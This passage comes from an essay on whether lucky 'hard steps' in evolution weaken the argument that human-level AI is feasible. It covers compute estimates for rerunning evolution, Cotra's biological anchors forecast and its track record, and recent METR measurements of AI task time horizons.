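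Shulman and Bostrom consider a related problem, in which disasters wipe out the organisms that have taken a step. They reply that long periods offer many more chances for hard steps to happen, which greatly weakens the effect at plausible rates of disaster. This answer is reasonable for large groups of animals but less reassuring for a single lineage of apes, since species often die out without any global disaster.

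Earth might also become uninhabitable for large animals sooner than for plants. If large animals could survive for only another 100 million years, a hard step that became possible 6 million years ago would have had about a 6 percent chance of happening by now, about ten times the earlier figure.

A late start to suitable conditions changes the calculation less. Hanson notes on Overcoming Bias that if there was only one hard step, the model applies to the part of the window that remains after the necessary delays. If humans had to wait for oxygen to reach roughly its modern level 400 million years ago, a single hard step after that would have had a 27 percent chance of happening by now. If the step also had to wait for apes, the chance would have been only 0.5 percent.

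The formula also assumes that the steps happen in a fixed order. If they could happen in any order, the gaps between them would have the same distribution, but the chance of completing them all would be higher. Carter considers a fixed order plausible. If he is wrong, a trait that seems to belong to the human lineage could have been possible, or even present, long before there were apes, and we couldn't measure its waiting time from the split.

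### Luck that the dates would hide

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, proposed how a hard step could look like a rapid change from apes to humans. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, she conjectures that designing a generally intelligent program from scratch is practically impossible, because the search for one grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck. This fits badly with the speed of recent human evolution, so she divided intelligence into two modules.

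Natural selection can improve the easy module gradually, but the hard module is too complex to find that way. Before the hard step, an early version of the easy module works with a crude substitute for the hard one, a rule of thumb that is good enough for a narrow range of problems. Then the hard module appears by luck in a chimp-like ancestor and replaces the substitute. Natural selection quickly reshapes the early easy module, which is poorly suited to working with this much better replacement. Fossils would show a few million years of rapid but ordinary evolution, without revealing the improbable event that started it.

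For this to work, the hard step must have been possible long before it happened. Kosoy recognizes that an ability in the easy module that evolved shortly before the supposed hard step would undermine her model. The best candidate she can think of is hands, which she dates to 100 million years ago. She expects trees to disappear in 600 million years, so about 14 percent of the time available for the hard step had passed when it happened. If only primate hands count, the figure is 8 to 12 percent, using Shulman's dates of 55 to 85 million years ago. That is early for a hard step, but not absurdly so.

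The conjecture behind the model is less convincing than the model. Several commenters on the post pointed out that a problem can be intractable in its worst cases and still have good approximate solutions that are easy to find. Human intelligence is presumably an approximation too. Others noted that clever animals outside our lineage leave little room for the hard module. Kosoy replied that she was more confident that a hard step existed than that it came between chimps and humans, and she later called her treatment of selection effects oversimplified.

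The two-module model doesn't depend on her conjecture, though. It requires only one important component that selection couldn't build gradually and an ancestor that benefited from it immediately, and dates alone can't rule this out.

An evolutionary dead end, in which the first nervous systems to spread prevent better ones from evolving, would be even harder to detect from the timing of evolution. If only one design in a million could be extended to human-level intelligence, such intelligence would be a million times rarer, but on the planets where it evolved, everything would still happen at the usual times. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the model would still work if nervous systems of any kind were a hard step, since a bad design would then rarely evolve first.

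In this scenario, the luck came with the first nervous systems, so nothing improbable had to happen between apes and humans. Engineers could still choose a design that works well at first but can't be extended. Shulman and Bostrom expect them to get past such dead ends more easily than evolution does, since they can abandon a design and start again.

A try-once step could have come much later. Hanson and colleagues show that when life must achieve something within a limited time or die out, the result is almost the same as a single attempt that either succeeds or fails for good. Our ancestors may have gone through such a step. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues inferred from modern genomes that the human lineage shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed that small for over 100,000 years. Later analyses dispute this. If the population did shrink that much,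 our ancestors may have been very lucky to survive, but AI engineers don't have to repeat their survival. A try-once step would matter to engineers only if the brain's design itself had depended on luck.

### What changed in the human lineage

Since the dates leave room for one lucky event, we can look for signs of it in brains, genes and tools. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Rodents pack neurons much less efficiently as their brains get larger, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh about 35 kilograms.

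This suggests that our ancestors enlarged an existing design. The hard step could have been the evolution of the efficient primate design itself, tens of millions of years before the split from chimpanzees. But crows and parrots also evolved brains densely packed with neurons, so dense packing alone is probably not a hard step. We also can't tell from neuron counts whether the connections between neurons changed in some important way.

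The human brain seems to have grown gradually. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) analysed fossil skulls covering the last 7 million years and found that most of the growth happened steadily within species, rather than in sudden jumps between species. Ordinary selection would be expected to produce this pattern, but Kosoy's model also predicts it after the hard module appears. The fossils are therefore evidence against a sudden increase in brain size, but not against a hidden trigger.

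Genetics puts some limits on what the trigger could have been. Suppose our ancestors had a breeding population of 10,000, generations of 25 years, and a one-in-80-million chance, per gene copy per birth, of a particular mutation. If that mutation raised the number of surviving offspring by 1 percent, the expected wait for it to appear and spread would be about 5 million years. That is far too short for a single useful mutation to count as a hard step.

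A specific pair of mutations takes much longer to evolve if the first is useless without the second. In 2008, Rick Durrett and Deena Schmidt estimated that one such pair would take more than 100 million years in humans. A hard step would probably need at least three specific mutations that are useless until all are present, with no other set that would have the same effect. This could have happened, but the known genetic differences between apes and humans don't suggest that it did.

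One of the best-studied differences is the gene *ARHGAP11B*, which exists only in humans and our extinct relatives. It began as a partial copy of an older gene, and a change to a single letter of DNA later gave it its present effect. When Michael Heide and colleagues added it to marmoset monkeys in 2020, the fetuses grew a larger, more folded cortex. Duplications and single-letter changes are common, and this gene is only one of many that affect brain size.

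Language is the most popular candidate for a single decisive event. In 2002, researchers reported that a version of *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, had spread rapidly through the human population in the last 200,000 years. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more varied set of genomes and found no evidence of this rapid spread. In 2025, Yoko Tajima and colleagues reported that mice made different calls when given the human version of another gene, *NOVA1*. Nearly all living people have this version, and Neanderthals lacked it. Mouse calls are much simpler than language, however, and the change in *NOVA1* is again a single mutation.

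Bart de Boer and colleagues (2020) modelled the idea that merge, the operation that lets sentences grow without limit, appeared all at once. They found that one mutation with a huge benefit was less likely to explain language than many mutations with small benefits. The selection effect doesn't change this, because if both routes exist, most species that have language will have got it by the more probable one. A single mutation is the better explanation only if there is no gradual route.

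Bonobos, among our closest relatives, show hints of a gradual route to language. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of calls from wild bonobos and found several combinations in which one call seems to modify the meaning of another, as "bad" does in "bad dancer". The combinations are short, and there is no sign that bonobos can extend them indefinitely. But part of what makes language useful may have existed before the human and bonobo lineages split, in which case less of language would have depended on a lucky event.

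The archaeological record also looks more like a series of changes than a single one. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. For most of that time, the tools were simple enough that each generation could have worked them out without building on earlier inventions. They became much more complicated only in the last 600,000 years or so, after our ancestors' brains had been growing for well over a million years.

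Technology can rise sharply without an equally sharp change in the brain. In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated groups whose members invent things and copy each other. When copying was poor, the groups lost inventions about as fast as they made them. Slightly more accurate copying let inventions accumulate, and each one made others possible. Selection could have improved copying gradually for millions of years before the results became dramatic.

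*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines the argument that AI may suddenly become much more capable, as humans did within a few million years of the split from chimpanzees, and an influential reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued in 2018 that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on culture, and that once these abilities became useful to our ancestors, selection could improve them quickly because it had done little to improve them before.

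If Christiano is right, humans evolved quickly because selection began to favor different traits, and no improbable mutation was needed. Our ancestors may still have needed luck to end up in circumstances where the benefits of better copying and communication outweighed the disadvantages of a larger brain. But engineers would need much less of that kind of luck, because they can choose which abilities to select for.

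## From the difficulty of evolution to the difficulty of AI

Engineers could imitate evolution directly with a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidate programs, discards the worst and copies the best with random changes. On a big enough computer, this might produce human-level intelligence even if nobody understood the result. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It shares its first two premises with their version of Chalmers's argument: evolution produced human intelligence, and doing so was therefore non-hard. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that our ancestors went through. If so, engineers will be able to evolve human-level AI on a computer.

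Chalmers's argument, called the argument from problem difficulty, relies on engineers' general ability to solve problems that were not hard for evolution, without specifying what method they would use.

### Which premise hard steps threaten

Hard steps cast doubt only on the second premise, which both arguments share. They are irrelevant to how fast computers improve and to how good engineers are at problems that evolution can solve without luck.

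If the second premise is false, human-level AI could still be easy to build. People have built radios and jet engines without any evolved example to copy. But anyone who expected AI soon would need a reason that didn't come from evolution.

The second premise is also stronger than the argument requires, since engineers can skip the origins of life and of complex cells. The argument requires only that evolution could get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence without extraordinary luck. Clever animals outside our ancestry and the dates of recent transitions support this weaker premise.

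Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't seriously undermine either argument. The second premise has strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. They are more doubtful about the third premise of the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because repeating so much selection would take an enormous amount of computing.

### How much computing a rerun would take

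A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second. A computer rerunning evolution would have to test simulated animals, which probably means simulating their brains as they grow, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals.

About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10<sup>24</sup> in all. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals, which brings the total to 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans add little to this, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons in total.

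The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The table shows the computation needed to run a billion years of evolution in one year, using the models that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

| Model | FLOP per second for each neuron | Computer speed needed (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 | 10<sup>34</sup>–10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>–3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
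| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Realistic neurons with many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup>–10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup>–10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup>–4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because even their least demanding neuron model gives a higher one. The corrected figure is 10<sup>34</sup>. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer they knew of, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. They said that another century of this growth wouldn't close the gap. That fits the corrected figure better, since a century would be just about enough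 to reach 10<sup>31</sup>, but reaching 10<sup>34</sup> would take about 120 years. Reaching 10<sup>44</sup> would take almost 190.

Extra processors can't solve every problem with simulating evolution. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation would have to compute each thousandth of a second of an animal's life in a trillionth of a second. A typical processor takes hundreds of times longer than that for a single step. Engineers would have to give the simulated animals much shorter lives than real ones, or wait far longer than a year.

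In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in evolution, which she used as a high estimate of what creating such AI could need. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation. In round numbers, neurons have existed for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. At any moment there were about 10<sup>21</sup> animals, and the average one did about as much computing as a nematode worm, 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives

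10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

This nearly matches the lowest total in the table, but the agreement means little because the highest total is ten orders of magnitude larger. Scott Alexander (2022) points out in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's figure treats all animals as nematodes, on the grounds that other animals hardly affect the sum.

Ege Erdil tried a different method, based on energy. Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the Sun each year. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and Erdil calculated from it that a year of sunlight could erase at most 10<sup>47</sup> bits. He then reduced this figure by about 11 orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real organisms are far less efficient than the limit, most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and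 Earth is about 100 times warmer than the temperature he had first assumed. That left 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

In a published draft, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the rates at which the human brain and body turn energy into computation. They got 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the body. They prefer the lower figure to Cotra's as an upper bound, and consider it cautious because most organisms should be less efficient than humans.

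The difference from Cotra's estimate is a factor of five, which is probably smaller than the error in either estimate. A human brain uses about 20 watts and is often thought to do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would be enough for about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. A total of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP would mean that only about one part in three million of that energy went into computation, and probably nobody knows that share to within a factor of five.

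### A world for the animals to live in

Most of these figures cover only nervous systems. Jennifer Lin objected to this in a review of Cotra's report. She argued that engineers rerunning evolution would also have to simulate a complex environment and bodies that connect brains to it, and that these could take up much of the total computing. She didn't estimate how much.

Other people's estimates vary enormously. Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations for comparison, the video game Minecraft and a model of Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for a billion simulated years would add between 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, too little to affect a total of 10<sup>41</sup>.

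At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate every atom. The blogger assumed 10<sup>10</sup> people with 10<sup>28</sup> atoms each, a factor of a million for other organisms and their surroundings, and one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, this comes to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is much too low, because a simulation has to calculate how the atoms affect each other. They also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

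The computation needed to simulate a world depends on how much of that world each animal needs. Suppose engineers use as much computation for the world as for the brains, which only doubles the total. On Cotra's figures, the world then gets 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per simulated second, or about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> for every square metre of Earth's surface. A patch 10 metres across gets 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about four times what Minecraft needs. That is probably enough for landscape, weather and fairly large animals. But if the world's computation is divided equally among 10<sup>21</sup> worms, each worm gets only 10,000 FLOP per simulated second. If every worm needed a world as detailed as a game of Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

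Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. AI programs already learn in abstract worlds such as games and mathematics, and engineers could design an environment that rewards reasoning more than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They reject giving the animals robot bodies to avoid simulation, because evolution would then run at real-world speed and might take millions of years.

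So engineers almost certainly wouldn't need 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP to simulate the environment, but they might need more than 10<sup>41</sup>, because nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence.

### Paying for evolution's luck

These estimates assume that one rerun is enough. If only a fraction *p* of planets pass the steps that engineers have to repeat, each rerun has a chance *p* of success, and engineers need 1/*p* reruns on average. The expected cost is therefore about

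10<sup>41</sup>/*p* FLOP.

For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, they would need about three times as many reruns, a difference that hardly matters because the estimates are so rough. The table shows the formula's results for different histories.

| What needed luck | Chance of intelligence on a suitable planet | *p* | Cost of a reliable rerun (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 | 1 | 10<sup>41</sup> |
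| Abiogenesis | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Eukaryogenesis | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A step in the evolution of brains | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |
| A step in the evolution of brains | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>53</sup> |
| Abiogenesis and a step in the evolution of brains | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |

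A simulation that starts with simple nervous systems skips abiogenesis and eukaryogenesis, so luck in either step doesn't add to the computation it needs. Intelligent life is far rarer in the universe described by the last row than in the one described by the row above it, but evolving AI there would take a billion times less computation.

The formula can overestimate the computation needed if the luck was spread over several steps. On Earth, all the steps had to happen before the planet became uninhabitable, but a simulation has no such deadline. Engineers can keep it running, or save a population that has passed one step and continue from there.

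Suppose *p* is one in a trillion. If a single hard step makes it that low, engineers need a trillion reruns' worth of computing, whether they run one long simulation or a trillion shorter ones. If two equally hard steps do, each takes about 700,000 times as long as one rerun, so the total is about 1.4 million reruns. With four equally hard steps, the total is only about 1,800 reruns.

Erdil relied on this effect when he estimated the correction for luck. He used Hanson's model of expanding civilizations, in which about one such civilization appears per 10<sup>20</sup> planets, after about 3 to 12 hard steps. He concluded that luck probably raises the compute estimate by no more than six orders of magnitude, so Ahuja and Schmidt give a corrected range of 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

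That range may be too low, because Erdil's saving depends on the total number of hard steps in Earth's history, while engineers have to repeat only the steps that concern brains. The evidence suggests that there were at most one or two of those. If there was only one, the saving disappears and the full factor of 1/*p* applies.

Erdil also suggested that no correction is needed if everything important about general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, since hard steps are usually much further apart. This is reasonable if the last step could only happen after apes evolved, but not if it had already been possible for hundreds of millions of years.

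### What luck does to a forecast

The amount of computing needed to rerun evolution matters to forecasters because it can serve as the upper end of a range, though hardly anyone expects engineers to rerun evolution. Suppose someone knows only that human-level AI will take more computing than anyone has used so far, but no more than a rerun of evolution. If these amounts are 20 orders of magnitude apart and every order is equally likely, each has a 5 percent chance of containing the amount needed, compared with 2.5 percent if they are 40 orders apart. Using 10,000 times more computing than before would give engineers a 20 percent chance of reaching human-level AI in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second.

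Doubling the range in this way would take an extraordinary amount of luck, with *p* at 10<sup>−20</sup>. If *p* is 10<sup>−3</sup>, the range grows from 20 orders to 23, and the share of each order falls from 5 to 4.3 percent. If *p* is 10<sup>−12</sup>, the share falls to 3.1 percent. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that *p* is 1 and a 20 percent chance that it is 10<sup>−12</sup> ends up with a share of about 4.6 percent. So even a substantial chance that evolution needed great luck barely changes the forecast for the next few orders of magnitude.

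Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computing makes sense only for someone with very little other evidence. If neural networks keep improving as engineers use more computing, that trend is better evidence about the next few orders of magnitude than any estimate of evolution's computing based on the number of nematodes.

The method also stops making sense if *p* is small enough. In Hard Intelligence, a reliable rerun of evolution would take 10<sup>1041</sup> FLOP, and spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude up to that figure would give each one only about a 0.1 percent chance. But even if rerunning evolution is hopeless, other ways of building AI may not be. When *p* is that small, forecasters should stop using evolution as an upper limit.

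Alexander reports that Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and gave 65 percent to three estimates based on neural networks, which ranged from 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. Her median date was 2052, which already looked too late by 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a follow-up to Alexander's review.

With these weights, raising the evolution anchor from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>53</sup> FLOP could lower the probability of transformative AI by any given date by at most 10 percentage points. The effect would be larger if the neural-network estimates were also too low. Those estimates assume that engineers have a design that works once it is big enough, and this is less likely to hold if the brain's design was a rare accident.

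### Does evolution tell us anything about engineering?

Moravec and Chalmers treat evolution as proof that human-level AI is feasible. Selection effects can't undermine the most basic part of this claim, that a physical system can be as intelligent as a human, because human brains exist. If our ancestors were lucky, that would only make such systems hard to find.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accepts this proof but denies that we can use biology to predict when AI will arrive. He argues through imaginary conversations, including one with Moravec. In 1988 the real Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the amount of computing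 an AI needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and Moravec had no way to estimate that.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to Cotra's estimates. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in different ways. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this only because we know so little about how either would use it. On this view, adding up the computation in nematodes doesn't help us estimate how much AI researchers will need.

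Yudkowsky also expects a well-designed AI to need less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can do the work of many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't always true. He adds that brains use about half a million times more energy than physics requires, but that doesn't show that they waste computation, since an efficient program can run on a machine that wastes energy.

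Alexander's review quotes some of the replies to the essay. Shulman argued that faster computers have improved AI more than additional human research has, partly because researchers tend to discover better methods once they have the computers to try them on. Kosoy objected that some old methods would fail with almost any amount of computing. For example, Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could never match a modern language model. Mark Xu answered that each method benefits from extra computing only up to a point, and that new methods raise that point.

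Kosoy concluded from Xu's answer that if researchers soon find the best method for whatever computers they have, they should match biology by the time they have as much computing as it used, or earlier if biology's method is poor. This supports a limited use of biology, but she was suspicious of the assumption that progress stays this smooth when the methods are very different.

Chess offers some evidence for both views. Christiano estimated that a team with a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing. A team with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware improved more than software did. But extra hardware could not have raised the old programs to the standard of 2015 programs.

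Evolution gives a better upper limit on how hard AI is than an old chess program does, because evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence. But this is true only if repeating evolution with the same amount of computation would usually produce it again. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, running it once more would almost certainly fail, just as running Eliza on a faster computer would.

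So if *p* isn't tiny, evolution gives a loose upper limit on the computation that human-level AI needs. Yudkowsky is right that this limit is a poor guide to when such AI will arrive. Cotra's lowest biological estimate, the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is 17 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor, and AI could need any amount in between.

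### Engineers' advantages, and the luck they might lack

Engineers could make the search far more efficient than natural selection. They can reward intelligence directly, whereas in nature a cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses too much energy or matures too slowly. If most animals die young, the ability to learn brings little benefit. Much of natural selection also has nothing to do with intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing the same fatal mutations, which engineers could avoid repeating. Engineers could also set tests that get gradually harder, and judge a design without simulating a whole lifetime.

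Engineers can also use gradients. A mutation is a random change, and natural selection favours it only if the animals that carry it leave more descendants. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how a small change to each of its adjustable numbers would affect its mistakes, and then adjust all the numbers at once to reduce them. Even for a network with a billion numbers, this takes only a few times as much computing as running the network. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would reduce the weight of Cotra's evolution anchor from 10 percent to 3 percent.

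Nobody knows how much computation engineers could save overall. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If it's 10, the expected computation falls from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP when *p* is 1, and from 10<sup>53</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> when *p* is one in a trillion. A saving of 25 orders would reduce 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which the K computer could do in one second. Since nobody has evolved human-level AI with so little computation, either the saving is smaller, the original requirement was higher, or nobody has found the right way to search.

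These savings might not help with a lucky step. Direct rewards and gradients speed up a search when small changes bring small improvements. In Hard Intelligence, no such smooth path leads to human-level intelligence. If several parts are useless until all of them are in place, following a gradient won't lead engineers to add any of them. Engineers could then keep improving designs that will never become generally intelligent, and do worse than evolution did on Earth.

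Lin gives another reason to worry about this. She thinks evolution searched a much larger range of designs than AI researchers do. Compared with the neural networks of 2020, brains have more complicated wiring and more complicated rules for how their activity changes from moment to moment, and their structure can change during an animal's life. If human-level intelligence depends on a feature that researchers aren't considering, they won't find it by using more computing power on their existing designs.

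But engineers can study a brain that already works, so they don't have to find everything by searching. The odds of correctly guessing 40 coin tosses in a row are about one in a trillion. If evolution's luck lay in the design of the brain, 40 yes-or-no facts about that design could in principle replace a trillion reruns of evolution. Even the odds in Hard Intelligence, 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, correspond to only about 3,300 coin tosses, which is roughly the amount of information in a stored paragraph of text. The hard part would be working out which facts matter among everything neuroscientists could record about the brain's 86 billion neurons.

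## How much the argument should move an AI forecast today

When Chalmers outlined the evolutionary argument in 2010, AI systems could do so little of what people do that testing them barely helped predict when they would match us. Evolution was one of the few other sources of evidence, and it gave forecasters a reason to think that human-level AI might not be extremely difficult.

Forecasters can now measure capable AI systems directly, and good measurements usually count for more than a prior. But they still have to judge whether progress will continue all the way to human level. If some ingredient of intelligence evolved only by luck, engineers may not have found it yet.

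### How the 2020 forecast fared

Cotra's forecast is the best-known attempt to use biology to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which her report came second only to people's own reasoning as a source of their views on when transformative AI would arrive.

Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, and then when developers would have that much. She counted better methods as extra computation, so if a new method halves the computation needed to train a system, each FLOP counts as two. Forecasters call this adjusted total "effective compute."

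According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly because developers used more computation. She also predicted roughly how fast they would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. But many forecasters now think her median date of 2052 is much too late, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

She and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox checked this against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and found that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year. It takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the first rate and about 12 years at the second.

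Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that methods would improve by about 30 percent a year, when they improved by about 200 percent. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, but she expected slower progress on transformative AI. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, such as training the best AI systems, than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the other main parts.

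When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) moved from 2043 to 2030. That doesn't confirm the model, because 2030 hasn't come and Crox already knew how fast AI had been improving.

The evolution anchor made little difference to any of these dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the highest and lowest biological estimates roughly cancel out. Keeping only the estimate for a human-sized brain doing tasks that last hours to days would give nearly the same forecast. Cotra's record therefore shows how hard it is to predict growth in effective compute, but it provides almost no evidence about whether evolution was lucky.

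### How far training runs are from the evolution anchor

The largest AI training run of 2025 with a published estimate used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The table compares this with Cotra's biological estimates and with the compute needed to rerun evolution if brains had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

| Computation | FLOP | Multiple of the largest 2025 run |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to adulthood | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/500 |
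| Largest published 2025 run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |
| Cotra's neural-network estimates | 10<sup>30</sup>–10<sup>36</sup> | 2,000 to 2 billion |
| Evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> | 200 trillion |
| Evolution, with one-in-a-trillion luck | 10<sup>53</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The biological estimates assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to include the improvements since then. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, the 2025 run was worth about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms. That is within a factor of ten of the lowest neural-network estimate but still about twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the anchor at 10<sup>45</sup>, which matches Erdil's estimate instead of Cotra's and would make the gap four orders larger.)

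If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years. But even with methods improving threefold a year, a training run would need nearly 3 million times as much computation as the 2025 run. At 2025 prices, that would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. The evolution anchor therefore remains a distant upper limit, with or without a correction for luck.

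### What current systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to complete it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the updated set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January.

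The latest time horizon figures are very uncertain because the best systems can already do some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with those tasks.

Each tenfold increase in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

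Critics also doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer has to be able to score every task, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. In real jobs, people may disagree about what needs doing or whether someone has done it well.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them.

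In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold increase is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI can do at that success rate at OpenAI is growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

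In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI systems are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

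Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six AI systems on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

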